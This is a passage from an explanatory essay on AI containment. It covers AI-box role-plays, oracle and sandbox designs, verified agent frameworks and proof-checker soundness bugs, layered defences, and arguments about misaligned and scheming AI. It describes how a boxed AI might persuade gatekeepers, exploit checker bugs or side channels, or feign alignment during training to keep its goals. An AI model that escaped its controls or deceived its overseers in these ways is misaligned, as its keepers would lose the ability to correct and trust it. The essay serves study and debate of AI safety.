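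Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* is about how far a boxed mind might get from a poor starting position. In a video adaptation, humanity receives a message from less intelligent, five-dimensional beings and realises it is living in their simulation. Over millions of years of their own time, humans study the aliens and their technology. They exploit weaknesses in the aliens' systems, build self-replicating machines and get out.

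The story makes it easier to imagine being the prisoner, and a reader who sides with the humans will probably feel that the aliens had no chance. But it is weak evidence, because the author decided that the plan would work. The humans also succeed largely because they have so much time. Keepers who controlled the speed of the AI's computers could remove that advantage by slowing them down, though they would also get their answers more slowly.

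### Chalmers on the leakproof box

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed creating advanced AI inside a virtual world whose laws allow no action that leads out of it. People could watch the AI's behavior and give it access to our world only once they had decided that it was safe. He called the ideal version of this a leakproof singularity. A singularity is a rapid rise to superintelligence as each generation of machines designs a smarter one.

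He concluded that such a box is impossible, or at least pointless. People have to observe the AI to get anything from it, and as soon as they do, information from its world affects ours. If the AI knows that people are watching, it can choose what they see, so its keepers would also have to stop information from leaking in. They couldn't talk to the AI or let it read human writing, which would teach it how their minds work. Even then, it might learn something about them from how they designed its world. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so their makers gave up this protection from the start.

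Chalmers considered an AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse, and concluded that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will." He based this largely on the AI's ability to persuade, since he expected it to work out exactly what to say to make people let it out. This claim is more speculative than the one about Alice, but his point about observation doesn't depend on it. Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems, because an imperfect box is almost certainly safer than giving an untested AI a body.

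In *The Singularity*, a later reply to commentators on his work, Chalmers noted that an earlier version of the problem exists in ordinary computer security. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" of stopping a program from leaking the information that people give it. Chalmers was replying partly to Yampolskiy, who held that people should never release a confined AI, even if they have reason to think it benign. Chalmers wasn't sure he agreed, because he thought someone would probably build an unconfined AI eventually, in which case it would be better for the first one to be benign. On this view, a box is for testing an AI before release and can't replace getting the AI's goals right.

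### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky tried to test the claim about persuasion by playing the AI himself. By his account, the first two games took place over private text chat in 2002, with Nathan Russell as the gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July. Each had to talk to Yudkowsky for at least two hours, and would receive money if he didn't let the AI out ($10 for Russell, $20 for McFadzean). Yudkowsky reported winning both games. *AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list message from July 2002, contains an early record of them.

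After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down fuller rules. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can resist in any way, including by dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced. The person playing the AI can't offer real money or hire anyone to make threats, and can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing certain words. But the AI player decides the results of any test within the game. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has provided one that works. Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky said that he had followed the rules for the AI player in both games. He has never published the text of either game.

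He later played three more games, after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two, which brought his record to three wins in five games, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Bloom and Multicore report in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that another player, Justin Corwin, ran 26 games with no time limit and won many but not all. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage describes beating one gatekeeper, then playing two more games to find out whether the win had been luck, and losing both.

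These results prove very little, and Yudkowsky called them "strictly anecdotal evidence". There were few games, and outsiders can't tell what persuaded the gatekeepers who gave in. Letting out a pretend AI also does almost no harm. Yudkowsky's two losses came after the stakes rose from $20 to thousands of dollars, which might suggest that real gatekeepers would be harder to persuade. But he also thought the later players were mostly curious, whereas he had chosen the earlier ones because they sincerely believed that no AI could persuade them. Five games are too few to tell which change mattered. A real AI might also have real cures to offer, which would give its gatekeepers stronger reasons to release it, though they would have stronger reasons to refuse too.

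*About the AI box experiment* makes a different objection. A boxed AI could only talk to the gatekeeper, but Yudkowsky was a real person who could have threatened someone's family or reputation. On this view, he showed only that he could get someone to post a message saying that they had let him out. His rules forbid such tactics, but because the conversations are secret, other people can't check whether the players followed them.

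The losses don't show that boxes are safe either, because a human played the AI and had a couple of hours to talk. A superintelligence might do much better. The wins do show that a gatekeeper who can't imagine being persuaded may still be persuaded, and so shouldn't treat that inability as evidence that no persuasive argument exists. This is a small example of the escape argument's conclusion, with a human in place of the superintelligence.

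In the games, the gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, while a real laboratory could require a committee to agree. Yudkowsky suggested trying committees in future games. The rules also exclude escape through Alice. If the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to get free, the AI player still hasn't won. The games therefore test only persuasion, and the dilemma about usefulness would remain even if every gatekeeper had won.

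*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* calls containment a "long lost paradigm" and welcomes RAND's attempt to revive it. It argues that people would be wrong to dismiss this work simply because Yudkowsky said long ago that it would fail. This seems fair, because the role-plays prove little.

### When the keepers open the box

The arguments so far assume that the AI's keepers want to contain it. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Kaj Sotala points out that they may choose to let it out, or even put it in charge of a large company. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) discusses their possible reasons, none of which requires the AI to outwit anyone.

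Profit is the most obvious reason to reduce human oversight. Companies automate work to save money, and a company that requires human approval for every decision may lose to a competitor that doesn't. The risk of an expensive mistake might hold back established firms, but start-ups have less to lose. Sotala gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch. Companies continued to trust algorithms with enormous sums afterwards. Armies face similar pressure, because requiring a human to approve each action slows a weapon down. In some missile-defence systems, operators have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

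Other keepers might release an AI out of conviction. Some philosophers have asked whether machines could have moral rights, and a designer could come to see an AI as something like a child that deserves its freedom. Someone desperate might release an AI they believe is dangerous. Sotala cites the economist James Miller, who points out that a person close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might rationally do so for a small chance that the AI would save them. This would be rational only for someone who cared mainly about their own survival, but one such person with access to the box would be enough to let the AI out.

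Keepers may also release an AI because they are confident that it is safe. They might think it is too weak to do harm or that they have successfully aligned it, and they could be wrong about either. A mistake about alignment then becomes a failure of containment. An aligned AI does not need to be contained, but keepers will think the same of a misaligned AI that has convinced them it is aligned. The two approaches are therefore more closely connected than Bailey's answer to Falkovich suggests.

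By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares found the debate about keeping an AI in a box rather quaint, because developers were training their AIs on computers connected to the internet, letting them run code, and giving them access to people's email and calendars. Customers wanted this, and it made money. Developers might still confine a more dangerous system, but they would have to give up a good deal of income to do it.

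An AI can also end up in charge without leaving its box. After years of good advice, people may stop checking its recommendations because they lack the time or the confidence to disagree. Officials also have a reason to follow the advice, since they are more likely to be blamed for a bad result if they overruled the AI. Sotala gives the example of a robot that locates hostile snipers and points them out to soldiers. If the soldiers trust the robot enough to shoot wherever it points, they are in effect carrying out its orders, and giving the robot its own gun would make little difference.

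## How secure a box can be made, and what that costs

Comparing a boxed superintelligence to a chess champion overlooks the fact that the AI's keepers set up the board. In an ordinary game both sides start with the same pieces, but the keepers could leave the AI only a king and give themselves a king and three rooks. A lone king can't checkmate, so the keepers can't lose, and they will win if they know a simple method. The AI's intelligence makes no difference, because its king never has more than eight moves and the keepers can plan for all of them.

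Smaller advantages are less reliable. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur player, describes a series of games against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. From the normal starting position, titotal had about a one in a million chance of winning. titotal won about 90% of the games when Stockfish started without its queen, about half when it started without two bishops, and only about 2% when it started without a rook. A rook is nominally worth almost as much as two bishops, but it is shut in a corner during the opening, so its absence made little difference at first. By the time titotal could use the extra rook, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. The keepers of a boxed AI likewise need an advantage they can use early.

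These results make the human's task look easier than it is. Stockfish assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly, which is a poor way to play when it can recover only if the opponent makes mistakes. Leela Chess Zero has a version trained to play with missing pieces against people who make human errors. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which this version started without a rook against strong club players and masters, who had at least 90 minutes each. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. In every game it lost, its opponent had an accuracy score of at least 97%. In fast games, a player needs nearly the strength of an international master to break even against this version when it starts without its queen. A handicap that is enough against one very strong player may therefore fail against another with a different style, so keepers who have tested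 a box on one AI should be careful about trusting it to hold the next.

Having fewer enemy pieces to watch helps a weaker player more than having stronger pieces. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played about 15 normal games of chess reports beating Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. Once Leela had only a king and a rook left, the domain was no longer rich, and the player could check every move available to it. According to the escape argument, keepers can't check a superintelligent AI's options this way.

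This works only if the keepers know all the rules. The evolutionary algorithm that turned transistors into a radio had, in effect, a resource that nobody had meant to give it. Hidden information is easier to deal with than unknown rules. In a variant of chess where players see only the squares their own pieces can reach, a king and rook can't always beat a lone king, but a king and two rooks can. The extra rook makes up for the poor visibility because both players still know how the pieces move. When the rules are uncertain, nobody can say how much extra force is enough. titotal accepts that the real world, with its secrets, betrayals and new technology, favours the more intelligent side more than chess does.

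### Writing the rules of the box

Keepers can write the rules of the software through which an AI acts, even though they can't know every rule of the physical world. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) do this for agentic frameworks, the programs that turn a model's output into actions such as sending a message or deleting a file. The framework accepts only actions of certain fixed types, and Moon and Varshney assume the AI might request any of these, with any details and in any order. For a small framework called PocketFlow, they have used a program called Dafny to check a proof that the framework never carries out a forbidden action.

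This is a serious answer to the escape argument. The keepers don't have to list the AI's strategies, because every strategy must end in a sequence of permitted requests, and the proof covers all such sequences. Moon and Varshney compare this approach to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity if active control fails, whatever has gone wrong elsewhere.

Suppose the rule is that the AI may never email anyone outside the company. A proof can guarantee this for every email the AI could write, but not that an email to an employee won't persuade them to pass something on. Moon and Varshney say that deception is outside its scope. They also assume that everything the AI does to the outside world goes through the framework. A bug in the operating system or the hardware could let the AI bypass it, so they advise running the framework inside an ordinary sandbox, which is a restricted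 area of a computer. Ordinary sandboxes have no such proof, and one flaw in the core of the Linux operating system went unnoticed for nearly a decade. The AI loses little usefulness under this method because it can still do most office work, but for the same reason the method does almost nothing to reduce the danger from persuasive or misleading content.

### Proofs that only a machine reads

The AI's keepers can avoid dangerous content by letting almost nothing out of the box. In one design, people write down a mathematical statement and ask the AI to prove it. A proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic, reports whether the proof is valid, and the machine then destroys the proof. Nobody sees the proof, so the AI can't use it to persuade anyone, and if the checker works, the AI can't get a false statement approved.

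The AI still chooses whether to supply a proof, and when. Keepers can deal with the timing by always waiting the same length of time before looking at the result. But they can't stop an AI from withholding a proof it has found, and one with long-term plans might use its refusals to steer people towards other questions. This influence would be slow and uncertain, but it means the channel isn't completely closed.

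Such an AI could settle mathematical questions and confirm that a computer chip or program meets a specification. In principle it could even deliver a whole design, if people asked for the alphabetically first design that meets the specification, one symbol at a time. The question determines each answer, so the AI cannot choose the design, but proving that no earlier design qualifies may be extremely hard. The greater limit is that people have to state what they want in mathematical terms. They can do this for a sorting program, but nobody knows how to do it for a medicine with no serious side effects.

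The guarantee also depends on the checker, and in 2026 a widely used one called Lean accepted invalid proofs. On 25 July someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to the security site Openwall (2026), both Lean and an independent checker, Nanoda, accepted it. Three days later a user traced the error to a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core meant to make the rest trustworthy. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expected more cases, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." In September the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), in which a fault in a function for cutting up text leads Lean to approve a nonsensical proof even though its kernel is working properly.

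Lean is a large system that can run code supplied along with a proof, and its developers fixed these bugs. A checker built for a box could be much smaller, with fewer places for mistakes. Fooling the checker also doesn't free the AI, as long as the checker can still only report "valid" or "not valid". It gives the keepers one false answer, and the harm depends on what they do with it. If they run a program because they wrongly think it is proven safe, the harm could be large.

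### An oracle with a short list of answers

An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assumes that at least one of the messages an oracle could send would get it released. Their low-bandwidth oracle can't send that message because it has to choose from a list that people have checked beforehand. Choosing among 1,024 answers conveys 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024), which is far too little for an argument or a blueprint.

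An answer picked at random would be the most dangerous one once in 1,024 times. So if the answer is the oracle's only influence, the oracle can make a disaster at most 1,024 times as likely as a random pick would. If acting on a random answer carried a risk of 1 in 10 million, acting on the oracle's answer would carry a risk of at most about 1 in 10,000. But each further question multiplies the factor by 1,024. After ten questions it is about 10³⁰, which is too large for the limit to give any protection.

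Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle care only about the reward for its present answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Splitting an answer between two oracles doesn't solve this. If each supplies 5 of the 10 bits and nobody can grade either half until both arrive, each can send half of a dangerous message.

The design suits questions where people can list the options but can't tell which is best. For example, they could ask which of many research projects to fund. To grade the answer, they would fund both the oracle's choice and a project drawn at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. They should avoid questions where naming an answer makes it come true. If an oracle predicts that a company's shares will rise, investors may buy them and push up the price.

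### A sandbox that lets nothing in

Chalmers's leakproof box had to keep the AI from learning how its keepers' minds work. In *side channels input versus output* (2022), the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) argues that information is easier to keep out of a computation than to keep in. A running computer gives off heat, sound and radio waves, so people nearby can always learn something about its activity. But a program that computes a fixed mathematical function gives the same result on every machine that runs it correctly. The result can't depend on the building or the people in it, so a mind inside the program can't discover them. For this guarantee, developers have to remove clocks, network connections, random numbers and anything else that could vary between runs. They also have to supply only data that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics and different programmers,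 such as games of Go that a program plays against itself.

*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* builds on this argument and puts the chance of such a leak at zero, with no loss of performance. Dalrymple's claim is weaker, since he accepts that no hardware is free of faults. For example, commenters on his post suggested that rounding errors might reveal how a machine divides up a long sum, and so hint at its design. They also suggested that a program might write to one part of memory so often that neighbouring bits flip, and use the flips as a crude clock.

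Dalrymple answered that memory faults are rare, at 0.2 to 20 per billion hours of a device's running time. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours, so the whole run would be expected to have between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults. A bit flipped by a cosmic ray also gives an AI no useful information about people. This is a good answer for accidental faults but a weaker one for faults that the program causes on purpose.

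The data given to the AI is a bigger difficulty. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that a superintelligence would learn more from any question than its keepers can estimate, so they wouldn't know when they had revealed too much. They can be fairly confident that Go doesn't reveal too much, but an AI that knows only Go can't do anything else. As a compromise, Dalrymple suggests simulations of solid objects, which would allow some engineering but add risk. To design medicines, an AI has to know real chemistry and biology, which the sandbox keeps out. The sandbox also doesn't control the AI's outputs, which Dalrymple agrees could influence anyone who reads them.

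### Boxes that work partly through motive

A low-bandwidth oracle is safe only if it cares about nothing beyond its present answer, which is a condition on its motives. Other designs depend on motive even more. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length, but it is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Suppose a machine erases 1% of the answers at random before anyone sees them. An automatic system later compares the erased answers with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. For the other 99%, the oracle gets no reward, and its keepers switch it off before they read the answer. The oracle doesn't know whether an answer will be erased, so its best policy is to be accurate in case it is, and it would gain no reward by manipulating its readers.

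The oracle forecasts a quantity *F* by giving a number *o*, and its reward after an erasure is −(*F* − *o*)². The best choice of *o* is the average value *F* would have if nobody saw the forecast. This protects the readers, but the forecast then describes a slightly different world from theirs. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network's errors fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones.

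The oracle can answer only questions that the automatic system can grade. For example, to ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be ready to test it whenever an erasure occurs. The design also assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the grading system. After an erasure, people must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.

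Switching a system off before reading its work may not remove every motive to deceive. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), considers an AI that works in complete isolation until its keepers shut it down and read the results. If it suspects that they are reading its work before the shutdown, it might write something to trick them into restarting it outside the sandbox. A counterfactual oracle would have a similar motive if it thought that readers could somehow get it a reward.

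*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines physical confinement with a limited motive. The AI exchanges text with a human operator in a sealed room, and the operator rewards it for good work. Opening the door ends the episode, and the AI is designed to maximize only the rewards from the current episode. Because it can't affect anything outside until the episode is over, power over the outside world would not help it earn those rewards. This makes it an exception to instrumental convergence.

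The AI has to understand this for the design to work. It might instead believe that its true reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and try to trick the operator into having someone alter that number later. Cohen and colleagues make such beliefs less likely by penalising theories of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode. They assume that an accurate theory needs more memory if it has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. They prove that, if this is true and nobody has tampered with the computer, a severe enough penalty will probably make the AI eventually lose interest in outside power. The proof doesn't cover what the AI does before then. Cohen and colleagues call their algorithm "not remotely tractable", so nobody can build it as it stands.

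This design allows more useful work than the others, because the operator can ask for a research plan or a medical treatment and carry the answer out of the room. But the AI gets its reward by convincing the operator, whether or not the answer is right. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, since people can find the mistake, learn from it and ask again. People can recover from most mistakes this way, but not from a faulty design that does permanent damage before anyone notices.

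Conitzer proposes a box for an AI whose main goal is to be shut down. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, with an off switch between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any AI capable enough to be worrying can break out and press the switch. A less capable AI can't reach the switch, so it pursues its secondary goal of being helpful. The keepers have to make sure that an AI with any dangerous ability can also escape the inner sandbox. Conitzer admits that they may misjudge some abilities, and that training might give the AI some other goal.

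All these designs share a risk. If the AI wanted something beyond its episode or its erased answers, it would have a reason to escape, and only the physical part of the box would be left to contain it.

### Whether layers multiply

Falkovich preferred layers because no single barrier has to be perfect if an AI must get past several. Suppose each of five barriers stops 90% of attempts. If they work independently, the chance that an attempt gets through all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that one shared flaw, such as a manager willing to release the AI, defeats them all. The chance of failure is then just over 5%, and adding five more barriers with the same flaw would hardly change it.

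The multiplication also assumes that attempts are more or less blind. An intelligent attacker can look for a weakness in each barrier and then make one attempt that uses them all. The risk then depends on the chance that every barrier has a weakness the attacker can find. If each of the five barriers has a 90% chance of having one, all five do with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%, even though the weaknesses are unrelated.

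Both problems appeared when people used a second program to check Lean's results. Lean (2026) describes a kernel bug that one such program, Nanoda, didn't share. But the researcher Ramana Kumar combined it with an unrelated bug in Nanoda, so that both programs would accept the same false proof. Lean reports another bug that also made Nanoda accept a false proof, although the developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, doesn't have it. A second checker still makes an attacker's work harder, but by less than multiplying the error rates would suggest.

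Different kinds of barriers are less likely to share a weakness, which is also one reason to add alignment as another layer. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends "dumb" barriers, because an AI might hack an advanced lock but couldn't kick down a wall without limbs. It also suggests asking several different oracles the same question without letting them communicate, so that a lie would succeed only if they all happened to tell the same one. But each added oracle is another system that might escape. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025), which proposes using many boxed superintelligences to check one another, lists this among its limitations. If each box had a 1% chance of failing, twenty independent boxes would have about an 18% chance of at least one escape.

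## The same argument turned on alignment

Several of the boxes just described are safe only if the AI's goals are what its keepers think they are. But Falkovich's remark that an AI may be misaligned in ways you can't think of can be spelled out as an argument with the same form as the escape argument:

1. What people want from an AI is too complex for anyone to write down in full.
2. The ways an AI's goal could differ from what they want form a rich domain, so nobody can list them.
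3. A more capable AI will have options and meet situations that its makers never considered, and some of these will bring out differences that had no effect before.
4. So the makers' failure to find a flaw in the AI's goal is weak evidence that there is none.

This is the parity argument. Like the escape argument, it is about how much makers can learn from a search that finds nothing. If they could find only 10% of the flaws in a goal, they would learn almost nothing from finding none, just as they would if they could find only 10% of the exits from a box. It doesn't follow that the goal has a flaw, or that a flaw would be serious, since it could be as minor as overvaluing green tea.

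The two arguments don't match exactly. One premise of the escape argument is that the AI searches for exits better than its keepers do. The parity argument has no such premise, because a goal can be wrong from the start without anyone searching for anything.

### Forbidding one bad plan at a time

People can make a mistake when they write down an AI's goal. If they try to fix it by forbidding the bad plan it leads to, the AI can switch to the most similar plan that the new rule doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI programmed to make people happy. At first it tells jokes, organises files and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power, and it begins to think of more effective methods.

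| What the programmers have just forbidden | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Give people heroin |
| Giving people heroin | Give them cocaine |
| Giving them any drug on the list of prohibited drugs | Invent a new drug that isn't on the list |
| Forcing any mind-altering drug on people | Build a separate machine to give them heroin |
| Letting any machine force heroin on people | Pay humans to do it |
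| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | Run advertisements persuading people to take heroin voluntarily |
| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Help landladies take out the garbage |

All seems well again after the last rule. The AI keeps getting smarter, until the programmers can no longer change its goal if it resists. It then works out that it could alter people's brains to produce huge amounts of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies to keep them happy.

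The programmers impose each rule by subtracting points from the score of any plan that breaks it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that heroin scores 90, cocaine 89 and jokes 10. A penalty of 100 for using heroin lowers its score to −10, so cocaine now comes first. The AI still picks the plan with the highest score, with no objection to the rule or intent to outwit anyone. The second-best plan tends to resemble the best one because the same features give both high scores.

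The story gives the programmers several advantages. They see every plan before the AI carries it out, the AI doesn't deceive them, and for most of the story it lets them edit its goal. Arbital accepts that the ending might not be fatal if the AI never stopped checking new plans with the programmers and letting them change it. Researchers call this willingness to be corrected corrigibility. But then corrigibility would be keeping people safe, and the goal would still be wrong.

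Patching doesn't always fail. If a noughts-and-crosses program has a bad habit of taking the centre square, its programmers can forbid that square and check that none of the other eight is a near equivalent. Chess has far too many possibilities to check, but programmers can state exactly what counts as winning, so they don't have to forbid bad moves one by one. Patching runs into trouble when an AI searches for whatever serves its goal, there are too many options to check, and its makers can't state exactly what they value. Similarly, when a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses may adopt the nearest one that is still legal.

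Arbital argues that a single rule against plans that people would hate wouldn't avoid all this, because short words can hide a great deal of detail. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated boundary, which nobody could learn from a few labelled examples. The boundary of "bad for people" is presumably more complicated still. Arbital therefore recommends giving an AI a list of the kinds of plan it may use, instead of letting it do anything that nobody has forbidden. This resembles the oracle that picks from a short list of checked answers, and it has the same drawback, since the AI can't use a good plan that nobody thought to allow.

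In the comments on the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that such a design was doomed, but he expected reasonable people to see this and not to build AIs that maximise a written goal with penalties added on. Yudkowsky suspected that any sufficiently advanced AI would end up maximising something over a rich domain, whatever its designers called it. Christiano predicted developers' behaviour well, since nobody made today's chatbots by writing down a formula for happiness. But developers who correct a model by training it on examples of its mistakes are still forbidding bad behaviour they have already seen, and those examples may not cover failures that haven't appeared yet.

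### When different goals produce the same behaviour

Developers train today's AIs by adjusting the numbers inside a network so that the behaviour they reward becomes more likely. They can't directly reward an AI's reasons for behaving that way. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth, regular arm movements, approving looks from its owner, or bright colours, and would probably end up with a mixture. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different results in an AI that was much smarter and could arrange its surroundings to suit itself.

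Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, describes three kinds of AI model in the interview *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*. Saints care about doing what we really want. Sycophants want our praise, even if earning it means doing things we wouldn't want. Schemers don't care about us at all, and please us only as long as that serves their own plans. All three would do about equally well on the tests developers use to select a model.

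Researchers disagree about which goals training is likely to produce. Some expect AIs to pursue reward for its own sake, others expect a collection of habits that each apply in certain contexts, and others an almost arbitrary long-term goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that all these predictions are justified in the same way. An AI with any of these motives would behave very well in training, so good behaviour there can't settle which prediction is right. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them. An AI could leave training with a harmless mixture of motives and later reason its way to different ones.

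Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which in a sense trained humans to reproduce. But when people invented sperm banks and egg banks, hardly anyone rushed to have hundreds of offspring. In an online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked whether people would pay $1 for a million children to be born, each with one of their chromosomes. A person has 46 chromosomes, so in genetic terms this is like having about 21,739 children, but 48.9% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the result too seriously, since the offer came from "a shady superbeing" and the respondents were hardly typical.

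In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025) draws the opposite lesson from evolution. Most people still want children, usually their own, even though contraception has made it easy to have none. So the desire evolution gave us has survived quite a large change in circumstances. Both sides have a point, because the example shows that learned goals can differ from what the training selected for, but not by how much.

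### When the AI knows that people are judging it

Makers could try to tell these goals apart by testing an AI in many situations. This works if its behaviour in the tests is a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere, but the AI may behave differently in the tests if it recognises them and has a reason to pass them.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) explains the reason with an example from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, in which people are training a robot to go to place A but it wants to go to place B. The robot has two training runs, then three more runs after people stop changing it. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes it and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once in five runs. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B in all three later runs. A robot that understands the set-up and cares about all five runs therefore does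 better by pretending to want A.

Carlsmith compares this to having your brain connected to a machine that keeps adjusting it to make you better at engineering widgets. If you would rather compose music, and hope to be free one day, you might engineer widgets as well as you can so that the machine doesn't change you. This strategy works only if the AI cares about what happens after the current task, understands how training works, and is right that good performance will protect its goals. Carlsmith knew of no AI that had developed such a strategy naturally, though researchers have since argued over whether some newer models do something like it.

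Tests can also mislead when an AI isn't plotting anything. *Scheming AIs* borrows an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which someone asks an AI whether it wants to help humans. The AI could say that it is a helpful assistant with no goals of its own. Or it could say that it wants many things, in some sense of "want", that some of them wouldn't help humans, and that it can't put all of its reasoning into words. Graders would probably prefer the first answer even if the second were true. They would then be training the AI to say what they hoped to hear, so its later assurances would be weaker evidence of its goals.

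The value of a test depends on how often a dangerous AI would fail it. Suppose a safe AI always passes, and there is a 50% chance that the AI being tested has a dangerous goal. If a dangerous AI passes 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that this one is dangerous to about 17%. If a dangerous AI recognises the test and always passes, the chance stays at 50%, however many times the test is repeated.

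The philosopher Marcus Arvan, in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), goes further and concludes that no amount of testing can establish that an AI is aligned. He compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until the AI gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Every observation before that moment fits both rules. That date has passed, but a later one can always be substituted. Arvan also offers a proof of his conclusion. The example alone is weak support for it, because the same reasoning would stop us from ever learning anything from experience. We could equally say that bread will nourish us until next Tuesday and then poison us. We ignore such rules because nothing would make them true. The worry about AI is more serious because an AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to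 change its behaviour on gaining power.

Arvan's other point, which doesn't depend on strange rules, is that no test has shown what an AI would do with power over humanity, because no AI has ever had it. People can simulate the situation, but they can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over and watch what happens.

### Whether acceptable goals are rare

So far the parity argument shows only that a flaw could go unnoticed. To show that one is likely, people often add a counting argument, as Falkovich did when he said that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human life. If training could produce any goal that leads to good behaviour in training, and most such goals are bad, then we should expect a bad one.

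Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody about a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 worked examples. There are 100 million possible sums, and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of ways to answer them all while getting the 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these ways get nearly every new sum wrong, so if we reasoned by counting, we would expect the network to learn nothing but its examples. In practice, such networks do learn to answer new sums.

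Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks had almost perfect scores in training but did no better than chance on new examples. Many of them were close neighbours of the network that ordinary training finds, which got 98.5% of new examples right, so ordinary training doesn't miss the bad networks just because they are hard to reach. It ends at a good network despite the bad ones nearby, so its result clearly isn't a random pick from all the networks that fit the training examples.

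Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that you should treat possibilities as equally likely if you know no reason to favour any. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show what is wrong with it. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until you say how you choose, and nobody chooses an AI's goal by drawing from a list of all goals. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges likens such reasoning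 to that of creationists, who count the possible arrangements of a protein and conclude that evolution could never have found one that works.

Evan Hubinger, who thinks some counting arguments are sound, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the possible sets of answers when they should have counted the networks that produce each set. Suppose a network has one megabyte of memory, or 8 million bits. If a table of memorised answers fills half of it, the other 4 million bits can be anything, so there are 2 to the power of 4 million such networks. If a short rule for addition fills a thousandth of it, there are 2 to the power of 7.992 million. Far more networks can add than have memorised the examples, so a correct count predicts that training will produce a network that can add, which is what happens.

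This supports counting arguments in general, but it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Training should favour whatever is simple to build into a network, and people disagree about what that is. One commenter on the essay argued that a capable schemer could have almost any goal, because whatever it wanted, its best plan would be to give the right answers in training. There is only one goal of being helpful, and there are very many others. The same commenter accepted that scheming takes more computation than honesty, since the schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this counts against scheming to some degree. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger said he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception was likely in neural networks, and nobody seems to have done the count for a real network.

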